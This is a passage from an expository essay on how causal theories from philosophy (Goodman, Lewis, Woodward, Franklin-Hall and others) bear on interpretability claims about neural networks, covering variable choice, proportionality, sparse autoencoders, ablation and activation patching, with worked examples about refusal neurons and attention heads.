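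His title refers to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds that people first examine after the date. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Similarly, *u* looks like a mixture to a researcher who starts from the units, but one who starts from *u* and *v* has to define *h*₁ as a difference. The network's case is harder than Goodman's because people can eventually find out whether emeralds are green or grue, while the two descriptions of the network agree about every output it could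 produce.

Experiments alone don't settle which causal model is correct. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* with an invented conversation. Sofia believes that *A* causes *B*, so she predicts that setting *B* to 5 will leave *A* varying as before. Omar does something that makes *B* equal 5, but *A* is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on *A* as well. When he tries something else and gets the results she predicted, she says she was right. She has let her model decide which actions count as interventions on *B*, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule every causal model that fits the observational data passes every experimental test. They also prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements together imply this rule. One is that an action counts as a particular intervention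 if its results match that intervention's. Anyone who wants a model that an experiment could refute has to give up at least one of the four.

A defender of *u* and *v* could respond to the third row of the table as Sofia would, by saying that overwriting *h*₂ left *y* at 3 only because it also raised *u* from 4 to 5. That arithmetic is correct, but researchers can avoid the dispute by stating in advance which numbers the code will overwrite and which it will leave alone. "Changing *v* with *u* fixed changes *y*" then correctly describes what happens when *h*₂ rises and *h*₁ falls together. The spurious attribution arises when someone reads *v* as the name of a unit and concludes that *h*₂ affects the output.

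Some lists of variables can still be better than others for causal analysis. Woodward's *The problem of variable choice* (2016) starts from the assumption that some are, and philosophers have proposed several limits on which descriptions may name causes.

### Setting a total without saying how

Sometimes a researcher names one variable to change without specifying what to hold fixed. Spirtes gives an example in which *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, and *C* records whether they differ. A researcher could change *C* by changing either *A* or *B*, and nothing about *C* makes one the better choice.

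Spirtes and Scheines (2004) work through a medical example with invented numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

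In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, a doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium changes the chance of heart disease to 0.1 if she does it with high HDL and to 0.8 if she does it with high LDL. A fifth of people in the population have high HDL and two fifths have high LDL, independently, which gives an overall rate of heart disease of about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore prevent a great deal of disease or cause it. Among people who already have a medium total, the rate is about 0.61, because most of them have high LDL. A randomised trial would give the rate for whichever method it used, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show that the method mattered.

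A variable that adds two things together isn't always ambiguous. In a second version of the example, both routes to a medium total give a 0.3 chance of disease, so the question has one answer. But total cholesterol is still ambiguous as a cause of another disease that depends on HDL alone. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) concludes from such cases that we should ask whether a variable is suitable for studying a particular effect, rather than whether it can be a cause in general.

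A direction in a network can hide the same ambiguity. Suppose that *h*₁ tracks harmful content and pushes towards refusal, while *h*₂ tracks a fictional setting and pushes against it:

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

In a network whose output *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ measures refusal, a researcher wants to raise the sum *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 0 to 2. If both units start at 0, she could set them to 2 and 0, which makes *y* equal 2, or to 0 and 2, which makes *y* equal −2. Steering usually moves the state along the direction itself, here (1, 1), so it would add 1 to each unit and leave *y* at 0. She might then report that the direction has no effect on refusal, although both units in the sum affect it. Moving along a direction holds everything perpendicular to it fixed, and here the perpendicular quantity is *h*₁ − *h*₂, which is the output.

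If a single unit instead mixes two signals, so that *m* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, and later layers receive only *m*, then setting *m* to 2 has one definite effect, because nothing later in the network depends on how the 2 came about. Claims about the signals are still ambiguous. More harmful content and a more fictional setting both raise *m*, so the effect of overwriting *m* can't be attributed to either one in particular. If the signals also reach the output by other routes, two prompts that give *m* the same value can lead to different answers.

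More data from ordinary runs won't necessarily expose a variable like *s*. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) illustrates how ill-defined variables can also mislead standard methods for finding causes in data, and proposes a way to detect such variables.

### How finely to describe the effect

A researcher also has to choose how to describe the effect. Suppose five heads contribute to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". None of them feeds into another, and their contributions add up to 3.142. The model answers "Rome" whenever the total is above zero.

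| Head removed | Its contribution | Total without it | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | −0.358 | Paris |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.542 | Rome |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.842 | Rome |
| 4 | −1.3 | 4.442 | Rome |
| 5 | 0.042 | 3.1 | Rome |

All five heads are therefore causes of the exact difference, but only head 1 is a cause of the answer "Rome". If we count only changes of at least 0.5, three heads are causes. Head 4 is like Lewis's doctor, because it pushed the model towards "Paris" but still counts as a cause of the exact margin by which "Rome" won.

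Very coarse descriptions have the opposite fault. Lewis considers a death defined so loosely that it occurs however and whenever the person dies. Only something that made an otherwise immortal person mortal could cause such a death. Similarly, no head is a cause of "the model gave some answer", because the model gives one whatever its heads do. Even a description that specifies the top answer can be too coarse. If ten heads each contribute 0.3 to a difference of 3, removing any one of them leaves 2.7 and the answer stays the same, though the ten together are responsible for it.

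Lewis noticed, in the case of the eight bullets, the temptation to use the exact description of an effect for some candidate causes and the coarse one for others. If we describe the death so exactly that each bullet is a cause of it, then a ninth soldier who held his fire also caused it, because his bullet would have made a slight difference too. Blaming the eight who fired but not the ninth would require a double standard, and Lewis knew of no account of how one would work. An interpretability researcher applies a double standard if she uses a small change in a logit to show that the head she favours matters and an unchanged top answer to dismiss other components. She can avoid this by fixing the metric and the threshold before the experiment and applying them to every component. Reporting the size of each effect also lets readers apply their own threshold.

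### Causes described by their effects

Researchers often name a component after what the model does, as in "the refusal unit" or "the unit active when the model refuses". Suppose a researcher searches ten thousand neurons and picks neuron 7 because it was active on every refusal in her set of prompts and on no other run. On those prompts, the refusal unit is active when the model refuses, but only because she chose it by that criterion. The pattern may fail on new prompts. The claim that neuron 7 *causes* refusals may be false even on the original prompts, as it was for unit B, which predicted refusal perfectly but had no effect on it.

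The link becomes a matter of logic if the description includes the output. Let *r* be 1 on every run where neuron 7 is active and the model refuses, and 0 otherwise. The model refuses whenever *r* is 1, but nobody could set *r* to 1 and then test whether a refusal follows, because the refusal is part of the definition of *r*. Dong notes that a causal effect is undefined when the two variables are logically related in this way.

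The problem is harder to spot when the description seems to be about an earlier stage. Lewis's example is the widowing of Xanthippe, which he defines as an event that happens where Xanthippe is when her husband Socrates dies. Without the widowing, Socrates would not have died at that moment, and his body would not have cooled when it did, so the widowing seems to have cooled the body. Lewis replies that there is no such event, because nearly everything in its definition concerns what happened somewhere else. He also describes the "centennial" of a conference, which takes place in the same spot a hundred years later, whatever is going on there. Without the centennial there would have been no conference, and the delegates would not have travelled home from it, so an event a century later would count as the cause of their journeys.

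If "the model was in a pre-refusal state at layer 5" means only that the model later refused, the phrase gives no information about the activations at layer 5. There would have been no refusal without that state, but only because the state is defined by the refusal. A trained probe that predicts refusal, by contrast, calculates its result from the layer 5 activations alone, so a researcher can change the activations it uses and see what the model does.

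Names of this kind can also change what they refer to during an experiment. In the backup network, "the unit that supplies the answer" is *h*₁ on the ordinary run. When an experimenter switches *h*₁ off, *h*₂ comes on, and the phrase refers to *h*₂ instead. "Without the unit that supplies the answer, there would be no answer" is false if it is about *h*₁. It sounds true because we hear it as saying that if no unit supplied the answer, there would be no answer, which is trivially true. Lewis warns against confusing the absence of a particular event with the absence of any event that fits its description.

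The reverse mistake is to describe an effect by its cause. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggested that an event could not have occurred without the causes that produced it. Lewis objects that it would then be trivially true that an effect would not have happened without its cause. If a researcher calls the effect "the refusal that neuron 7 produced", ablating neuron 7 is bound to remove it, even if the model still refuses in the same words.

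A cause can still be named by its role. Lewis accepts that a poker's loss of heat is a genuine event that makes the poker shrink, although he thinks "heat" means whatever plays a certain causal role. The phrase refers to a slowing of molecules, which a physicist could describe without mentioning heat. "The refusal direction" is also harmless if it stands for a particular list of numbers. If a researcher removes that direction from the activations, the model may or may not still refuse.

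## Which descriptions of a component are fit to name causes

Any list of numbers of the right length defines a direction in a layer's activations, and most of these directions explain nothing of interest. Philosophers have proposed several requirements that a variable should meet before anyone calls it a cause. They developed most of these requirements using examples from medicine and animal behaviour, and some rule out far fewer variables in a neural network, where a program can set any activation to any value.

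### Requirements on variables

In *The problem of variable choice*, Woodward defends several criteria for choosing variables within his interventionist theory. Interventions on a variable should have definite effects, and a researcher should be able to set each variable independently of the others. Relationships between the variables should be stable, meaning they continue to hold when background conditions change. The description should be sparse, so that each effect depends on few causes.

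Dong gives two conditions for a well-defined intervention. The effect must be determinate under an ideal intervention, and the researcher must be able to work it out from the interventions and data available to her. The ideal intervention need not be feasible. Nobody could double the distance to the moon without disturbing anything else, but a researcher can still calculate the effect on the tides from Newtonian mechanics.

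Dong contrasts this with a stricter rule from the statistician Paul Holland, who accepts only treatments, such as drugs and diets, as causes. Holland excludes attributes such as race because nobody can change them without changing much else about a person. His rule allows any activation in a network as a cause, since a program can change it. Dong's conditions exclude the description "recognised as harmful" until someone ties it to particular activations.

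The independence requirement prevents double counting. Total cholesterol, HDL and LDL can't all be variables in one causal model, because any two of them fix the third. A layer's state and one of its neurons can't both be variables either, because the state fixes the neuron's value. But in a layer of *n* neurons, any *n* directions meet the requirement if none is a linear combination of the others, because a program can set their coordinates to any combination of values.

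Stability is a matter of degree. A neuron whose ablation stops refusals in English, French and Hindi is a more stable cause than one whose ablation stops them only in English. Sparsity is the only one of Woodward's criteria above that counts against the mixed variables *u* and *v* of the earlier example, since the output was *h*₁ in one description and *u* − *v* in the other. But sparsity doesn't favour single units in general. If the output had been *h*₁ − *h*₂, the sparser description would have used that difference as one variable.

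### The pigeon that pecks at red

Proportionality concerns how much detail a cause should include. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red and nothing else. It sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Most people find "it pecked because the chip was red" a better explanation than "it pecked because the chip was scarlet".

Yablo's test rules out descriptions of a cause that are too specific or too general for the effect. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet chip. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a red chip of another shade, and "coloured" is too general, because it wouldn't have pecked at a chip that wasn't red. The same test applies to activations. Suppose a model refuses whenever a certain neuron is above 2, and on one run its value is 3.7. "The neuron was at 3.7" is too specific a cause of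 the refusal, and "the neuron was above zero" is too general.

Woodward's version of proportionality applies to variables. A causal claim should accurately describe the conditions under which the effect would be different, and include nothing else. A variable that distinguishes every shade of red fails the second part, since most of its distinctions make no difference to the pigeon's response. Woodward treats proportionality as one of several virtues of an explanation, so a claim can lack it and still be true.

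### Franklin-Hall's objection

Interventionists allow anything that can take at least two values to be a variable. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that given this freedom, proportionality can't single out the explanations that scientists give.

She first takes Woodward's definition literally. "The chip's being scarlet caused the pecking" is incomplete until we know the alternative to scarlet. If it is "not scarlet", the claim is inaccurate, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. But if it is cyan, scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, which is as exact a match as red and not red. Proportionality therefore gives no reason to prefer "red". The same method works for any event if one value of the variable is the exact state of affairs beforehand and the other is some equally exact state that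 would not have produced the event.

Suppose a researcher ablates a component by overwriting its activation of 3.7 with 0, and the model's refusal disappears. She has compared two values from a continuous range. Her result is equally consistent with the refusal being caused by an activation of 3.7 rather than 0, an activation above 2, or an activation above zero. She would have to try other values to tell these claims apart.

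An interventionist could also require exhaustivity, meaning that a variable's values together cover every way the effect could have come about or failed to. This requirement would favour variables that are too broad. It would rank "red or not red" above "scarlet or cyan", which covers less. But suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The requirement would then favour a variable that is 1 if any of these things happens or the chip is red, and 0 otherwise. By the same standard, an ecologist should explain a fall in the number of rabbits by citing "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake" rather than a rise in the number of foxes, even though the list tells us almost nothing about what happened.

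Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability does not solve this problem, because the background conditions can be put into the variable. Red causes pecking only if there is light and the nerve pathway from the pigeon's eye to its brain is intact, and food may need air to carry its smell. The long "or" variable depends on all these conditions at once, so it is less stable than red alone, and a compromise between exhaustivity and stability might favour red. But the variable can be rewritten as "red in good light with an intact nerve, or food with enough moving air, or …". This version matches the effect exactly and covers every case, and no change in the background can disrupt it. It satisfies all three standards without compromise but is still nearly empty.

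A similar variable for a network would sort every possible state of the whole residual stream at some layer by whether the model goes on to refuse. With the weights fixed, this variable predicts refusal perfectly, but it doesn't show what the states that lead to refusal have in common.

Franklin-Hall considers two ways to restrict the choice of explanatory variables. One is to accept only "natural" properties, an idea from Lewis. She is wary of this because philosophers would probably take their list of natural properties from whatever scientists already use. The other is to prefer variables that people can control. This would rule out little in a network, since researchers can control every activation.

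### Keeping separate causes separate

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that covering more cases is an improvement only if no information is lost. For an interventionist, explaining an outcome means identifying interventions that would have changed it. The red explanation includes everything in the scarlet-or-cyan one, because turning the chip cyan is one way of making it not red, and it adds information about other colours. But "red, food or tickling" loses the information that changing the chip's colour alone would have prevented the pecking, since it implies only that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked if all three had been absent.

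Blanchard adds a principle of specificity. If a cause joins several independent conditions with "or", and changing only one of them would have altered the outcome, it is better to name just that one. Adding "or tickled" wrongly suggests that not tickling the pigeon might have prevented the pecking, when nobody was tickling it. The principle doesn't favor "scarlet" over "red", because shades aren't independent conditions, since a chip can't have two at once. Whatever shade of red the chip had, making it not red would have stopped the pecking. Applied to Franklin-Hall's last variable, the principle leaves "red, in good light, with an intact nerve", which is wordy but no longer empty.

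Blanchard intends this reply only for single events, and he accepts a long list of causes as a good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. The reply also needs an adjustment when causes are redundant. If someone tickles the pigeon while it looks at a red chip, changing the chip's colour makes no difference to whether it pecks, so Blanchard has to consider what would have happened without the tickling. The max network needs the same adjustment because either of two units is enough to produce a refusal.

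Woodward's own answer, which Blanchard reports and endorses, is about general causal claims. If red, tickling and food are separate variables, the model correctly predicts that a blindfolded pigeon will still peck when tickled. Combining them into one variable hides this. For the same reason, a researcher who suspects that two attention heads cause a behavior should give each head its own variable before describing the pair as a unit.

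McDonald argues in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that the fault lies in the variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. She requires a variable's values to be exhaustive, meaning it must take at least one of them, and exclusive, meaning it can take at most one. Both requirements are relative to a range of possibilities. If the chip could have been beige, "scarlet or cyan" isn't exhaustive. But if the chip came from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, the variable is exhaustive, and being scarlet is a proportional cause of the pecking.

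McDonald uses this to defend the stronger view that only proportional causes are genuine causes. Critics say that this view makes ordinary claims false, such as "drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death", which seems too specific because eating hemlock would also have killed him. McDonald answers that we normally assume the alternative to drinking it was consuming none. If eating it was a real possibility, he could have done both, so drinking and eating need separate variables. If we then hold fixed that he doesn't eat it, he dies if and only if he drinks it. "Consuming hemlock" is the proportional cause only if he was bound to consume it one way or the other, say because his jailer could afford either the leaves or the drink but not both.

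McDonald's reply deals well with "scarlet or cyan", but her two definitions alone don't exclude the long "or" variable, which always takes exactly one of its two values. Excluding it takes her further advice that things which can happen together belong in separate variables, which is close to Blanchard's point. Her account also depends on the range of possibilities, which someone has to choose. In an interpretability experiment, the prompts largely determine that range. If every prompt in a study puts a neuron either near 0 or near 4, the study can't show whether the model would refuse at 2.

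### Causes relative to a set of variables

Even with these requirements, more than one set of variables will often qualify. Some philosophers consider this harmless. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock accept that no set of variables is uniquely correct. They think we can still criticise a choice whose equations make inaccurate, misleading or incomplete predictions about observations and interventions. On this view, a causal claim is objective once we specify the variables, just as a claim about speed is objective once we specify what the speed is relative to.

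Whether *X* is a direct cause of *Z* depends on which variables a model includes. If *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*, then *X* is a direct cause of *Z* in a model that omits *Y*, but not in one that includes it. Woodward has tried to avoid this relativity for causation in general by counting *X* as a cause if at least one set of variables correctly represents it as one. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) argues against this change because it produces two notions of unmediated causation that sometimes conflict, even though the conflict doesn't affect what anyone could manipulate within a given set of variables. The paper concludes that interventionists should accept relativity.

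Neural networks provide another reason for causal claims to name their set of variables. If a claim has to hold for only one suitable set, and the choice of sets is unrestricted, then the idle unit *h*₂ in the change-of-variables example is a cause of the output, because it has an effect under its other name, *v*.

Halpern proves that whether one event counts as a cause of another can keep changing as a model becomes more detailed, which makes it less comfortable to treat causation as relative to a model. He starts with two variables, *A* and *B*, that depend only on the input, so *A* = 1 is not a cause of *B* = 1. He then adds variables step by step without altering the relationships already in the model. After the first step *A* = 1 is a cause of *B* = 1, after the second it isn't, and the answer alternates indefinitely.

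Researchers can keep adding variables to a causal model of a network until it includes every number the program computes. But a model with billions of variables is no use as an explanation, so they work with far fewer, and adding one more component could reverse a conclusion. The claim "Head 9 caused the answer" is therefore incomplete without stating which other components were in the causal model and which of them were held fixed.

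### Where the architecture favours a description

A network's architecture sometimes gives a better reason than any general principle to prefer one set of variables. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), ReLU outputs (1, 0).

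ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same inputs are (1.41, 0). ReLU applied along those axes would change nothing, and rotating back would give (1, −1), so a network with rotated neurons would compute something different. Researchers say that a layer with ReLU has a *privileged basis*, meaning a set of axes that the computation itself treats differently from other axes. Attention heads are distinct units for a similar reason, because each head calculates its own attention weights in a separate nonlinear step.

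The residual stream lacks such axes. Later components multiply it by matrices of weights. Let *h* be its state, *W* a later component's matrix and *R* any rotation. If we store *Rh* instead of *h* and replace *W* with *WR*⁻¹, the later component receives

(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

which is exactly what it received before. The same adjustment to every matrix that adds to the stream or takes from it leaves all the model's outputs unchanged. The normalisation steps between layers don't prevent this, because a programmer can move their coordinate-by-coordinate scaling into the neighbouring weights. So "coordinate 512 of the residual stream" has no special status in the computation. Training can still leave traces in individual coordinates, since common training methods adjust the step size for each weight separately, but a researcher would have to look for such traces in each model.

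A privileged basis doesn't make a value of 3.7 in one neuron comparable with 3.7 in another, because doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it changes the neuron's value but not the network's output. It also doesn't imply that individual neurons are the best causes to name. The next step in the computation takes weighted sums of neurons, and the output may depend on such a sum.

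### What sparse autoencoders assume

Researchers often use SAE features to describe the residual stream because it has no obvious axes of its own. An SAE approximates a state *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is zero or a positive number for how active that feature is. There are usually many more features than coordinates in *h*. During training, a penalty or a limit keeps most features at zero.

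Anyone who treats these features as the network's own variables assumes that the network represents information as sums of directions and uses few of them at a time. The second assumption matters for the independence requirement. Three directions of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. Setting all three features to 1 therefore gives the same state as setting all three to 0, so a researcher can't set them independently. The description works only if the network never uses all three together.

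Favoring few active features also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a network represents "scientist" and "German" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the two often occur together, each at strength 1. With a feature for each, the total activity is 2. A single feature pointing midway between them gives the same state with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). So an SAE with spare features and a penalty on total activity will tend to learn "German scientist" as a feature, whether or not the network uses the combination as a unit.

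In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated whether SAEs find a complete list of basic features. They took features from a larger SAE and inserted them into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's approximation of the activations, which showed that they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. The others resembled features the smaller SAE already had and could replace them.

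Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the larger SAE's feature directions, to find out whether these directions were themselves combinations. Many were, and their parts often matched features of a smaller SAE. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researcher's choice of SAE size therefore partly determines which candidate causes she finds. They suggest choosing a size that suits the task, or looking for basic units with other methods.

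Their results are about descriptions and don't show that intervening on the Einstein feature has no effect. Proportionality helps a researcher choose a description. If the model's answer stays the same when she replaces the Einstein feature with one for Marie Curie, "Einstein" was too specific. If the answer changes, "scientist" was too general. Either way, she still has to check that the label matches what the feature responds to.

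### One claim at three grains

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the model refuses when *n*₁ + *n*₂ is above 2, while *n*₃ determines only the language of the reply. On one harmful request in English, the layer's state is (1.5, 1.5, 4), and the model refuses. A researcher might attribute the refusal to neuron 1, to the direction (1, 1, 0) or to the whole layer.

| Claimed cause | Intervention | New state | *n*₁ + *n*₂ | Result |
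|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Set it to 0 | (0, 1.5, 4) | 1.5 | Complies in English |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | Remove it from the state | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | Complies in English |
| Whole layer | Copy the state from a harmless French request | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | Complies in French |

Each intervention stops the refusal, so an interventionist will accept all three claims.

The claim about neuron 1 is the least stable. On another request, with the state (1.5, 2.5, 4), setting neuron 1 to 0 leaves a sum of 2.5, and the model still refuses. Even on the first request, the proportional cause is "neuron 1 was above 0.5", and that threshold depends on neuron 2. Neuron 1 has the advantage of belonging to a privileged basis, but the refusal depends only on its sum with neuron 2.

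The direction *n*₁ + *n*₂ is a better candidate for the cause of refusal. The model refuses exactly when this sum is above 2, whatever the value of *n*₃ and however the sum is divided between *n*₁ and *n*₂. Setting the sum therefore has a definite effect on refusal.

The whole layer's state determines the outcome, so the claim about it is very stable. But the state also includes the language and how the sum is divided between *n*₁ and *n*₂, neither of which affects refusal. The researcher could group the states into those that lead to refusal and those that don't. On its own, this grouping gives Franklin-Hall's nearly empty variable. The grouping becomes informative when someone finds the rule "*n*₁ + *n*₂ is above 2", because they can then sort the states without running the rest of the network.

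The ranking depends on the effect. Neuron 3 is the proportional cause of the model replying in English, and the direction (1, 1, 0) is irrelevant to it. The whole layer is still a cause, as it is of nearly anything the model does with information that passes through it.

Nobody knows the equation for a large model, so a researcher has to test the claim about the direction. She would set *n*₁ + *n*₂ to several values on both sides of the supposed threshold, using requests on different topics and in different languages. She would also hold the sum fixed while changing *n*₃ and the balance between *n*₁ and *n*₂. If the model then switched between refusing and complying, the direction would be too coarse a description of the cause.

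## What removing or replacing one component shows

The three-neuron example had a known equation, so anyone could calculate what each intervention would do. In a trained model, researchers have to run the intervention to see its effect. Most experiments change one component at a time, either by ablating it or by patching in its output from another prompt. With both methods, researchers must choose what to overwrite, what to replace it with and which prompts to use, and each choice can change which components seem to matter.

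### Removing a component

In an ablation experiment, a researcher runs the network twice on each prompt, once normally and once with code that overwrites the component's output. She repeats the second run for each component she wants to test.

Code meant to remove one attention head can easily overwrite the wrong numbers. A GPT-2 layer joins the outputs of its attention heads end to end, then multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, the code has to zero that head's numbers before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the multiplication, when every number already contained contributions from all the heads. On a task where GPT-2 small repeats a short list of words, the effects measured with the wrong and right versions had a correlation of 0.057 across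 the 144 heads, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

Accuracy can also miss an ablation's effect when the model's score is near 0 or 100 per cent. GPT-2 small got 0 per cent of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5 per cent, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the correct answer shows the damage in both cases.

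Removing any component of a network tends to do some harm, so the effect should be compared with that of removing random components. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. These five heads matter for copying. But ablating them also hurt arithmetic, and the gap between the two effects was not reliably larger than for random heads (*p* = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), so the evidence doesn't show that they matter for copying in particular.

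Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same problem in five larger models. They studied circuits, which are sets of components that researchers hold jointly responsible for a behaviour. For most of their six tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLPs did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But it did little more harm than ablating a circuit they had found for a different task. That difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

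### What to put in its place

A component's ordinary output may never be close to zero, which can make zero a poor replacement for it. Suppose a head outputs a number between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt, and the later layers have adapted to a steady 5. Setting the output to 0 removes both the small variation, which carries all the head's information about the prompt, and the constant that the later layers depend on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspected that this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

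Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this deletes the information that varies across the prompts and keeps the information that is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what it deletes. For example, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name had occurred twice, which is part of what the model needs to find the answer. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

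The average of a component's outputs can be a value that the component never produces. If a unit outputs 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, its mean output is 2. Resample ablation avoids this by using the component's output on another prompt, chosen at random, but that output may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed about the current prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is harm from the new value itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or disrupt later layers. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's performance least. Like zero and the mean, this constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra harm from using zero or the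 mean must be spoofing.

On the name task, the median component's effect under this optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of its effect under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resample ablation and 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the effect measured under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five selected heads from the model Llama-3.1-8B lowered its performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation. The gap is smaller than the variation between samples of problems. Such agreement is good evidence that the replacement value doesn't cause the effect.

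van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found no such agreement in a model that writes equations to fit data. They overwrote all the components under study at once, on inputs for which the model should write a logarithm. With average values, the logarithm stayed among the model's top three guesses 12 per cent of the time. With values from inputs that called for other operators, it stayed there 54 per cent of the time. The circuits that they then found for the logarithm had 50 components with the first replacement and 84 with the second.

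### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching needs three runs. In this example, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". The metric is again the logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris".

1. On the clean run, the metric is 2.0, and the researcher saves the components' outputs.
2. On the corrupted run, the metric is −1.0.
3. On the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one head's output from the clean run. The metric is now 0.5.

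The usual summary is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5

The patch recovered half the effect. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the metric unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the metric. Values outside this range are possible, and the recoveries of different components need not add up to 1.

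A patch can score well just by disrupting the model. On the corrupted run the model favours "Paris". If a patch disrupts the model enough that it favours neither city, the metric rises from −1.0 to 0, a recovery of one third, even though no information about Rome has reached the output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately, which would show that the difference improved because the "Paris" logit fell.

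Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching will find components that distinguish the two people. It won't find a component that makes the model answer with a country, even if ablating that component would ruin the answer, because the component does the same thing on both prompts.

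Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that encode its key words, instead of swapping the words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares the two methods. When GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and barely stood out. On the name task, noise made one early head look harmful, although other evidence indicates that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Noise largely erased the head's usual attention pattern, so it probably disrupted the head itself.

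### Necessity and sufficiency

Denoising copies a component's clean output into a corrupted run, as in the Colosseum example, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a component's corrupted output into a clean run and tests whether its clean output is necessary to keep the behaviour. Ablating a component on an ordinary run also tests necessity.

The two tests can give different results for the same head. Suppose noising the head lowers the metric from 2.0 to 1.4. The loss is 0.6 out of a gap of 3.0, or one fifth, although denoising the head recovered half of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such differences with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. In the table, 1 stands for the clean value and 0 for the corrupted one.

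| How C combines A and B | Clean A in a corrupted run | Corrupted A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C is 1 only if both are 1 | A = 1, B = 0, so C = 0: not restored | A = 0, B = 1, so C = 0: lost |
| C is 1 if either is 1 | A = 1, B = 0, so C = 1: restored | A = 0, B = 1, so C = 1: kept |

Suppose components A and B are both inputs to C. A is necessary but not sufficient if C needs both inputs, and sufficient but not necessary if either one is enough. In both cases, testing B would give the same results, so passing either test doesn't make A the only cause. Failing the necessity test also doesn't show that a component was idle, since a backup component may have taken over its work.

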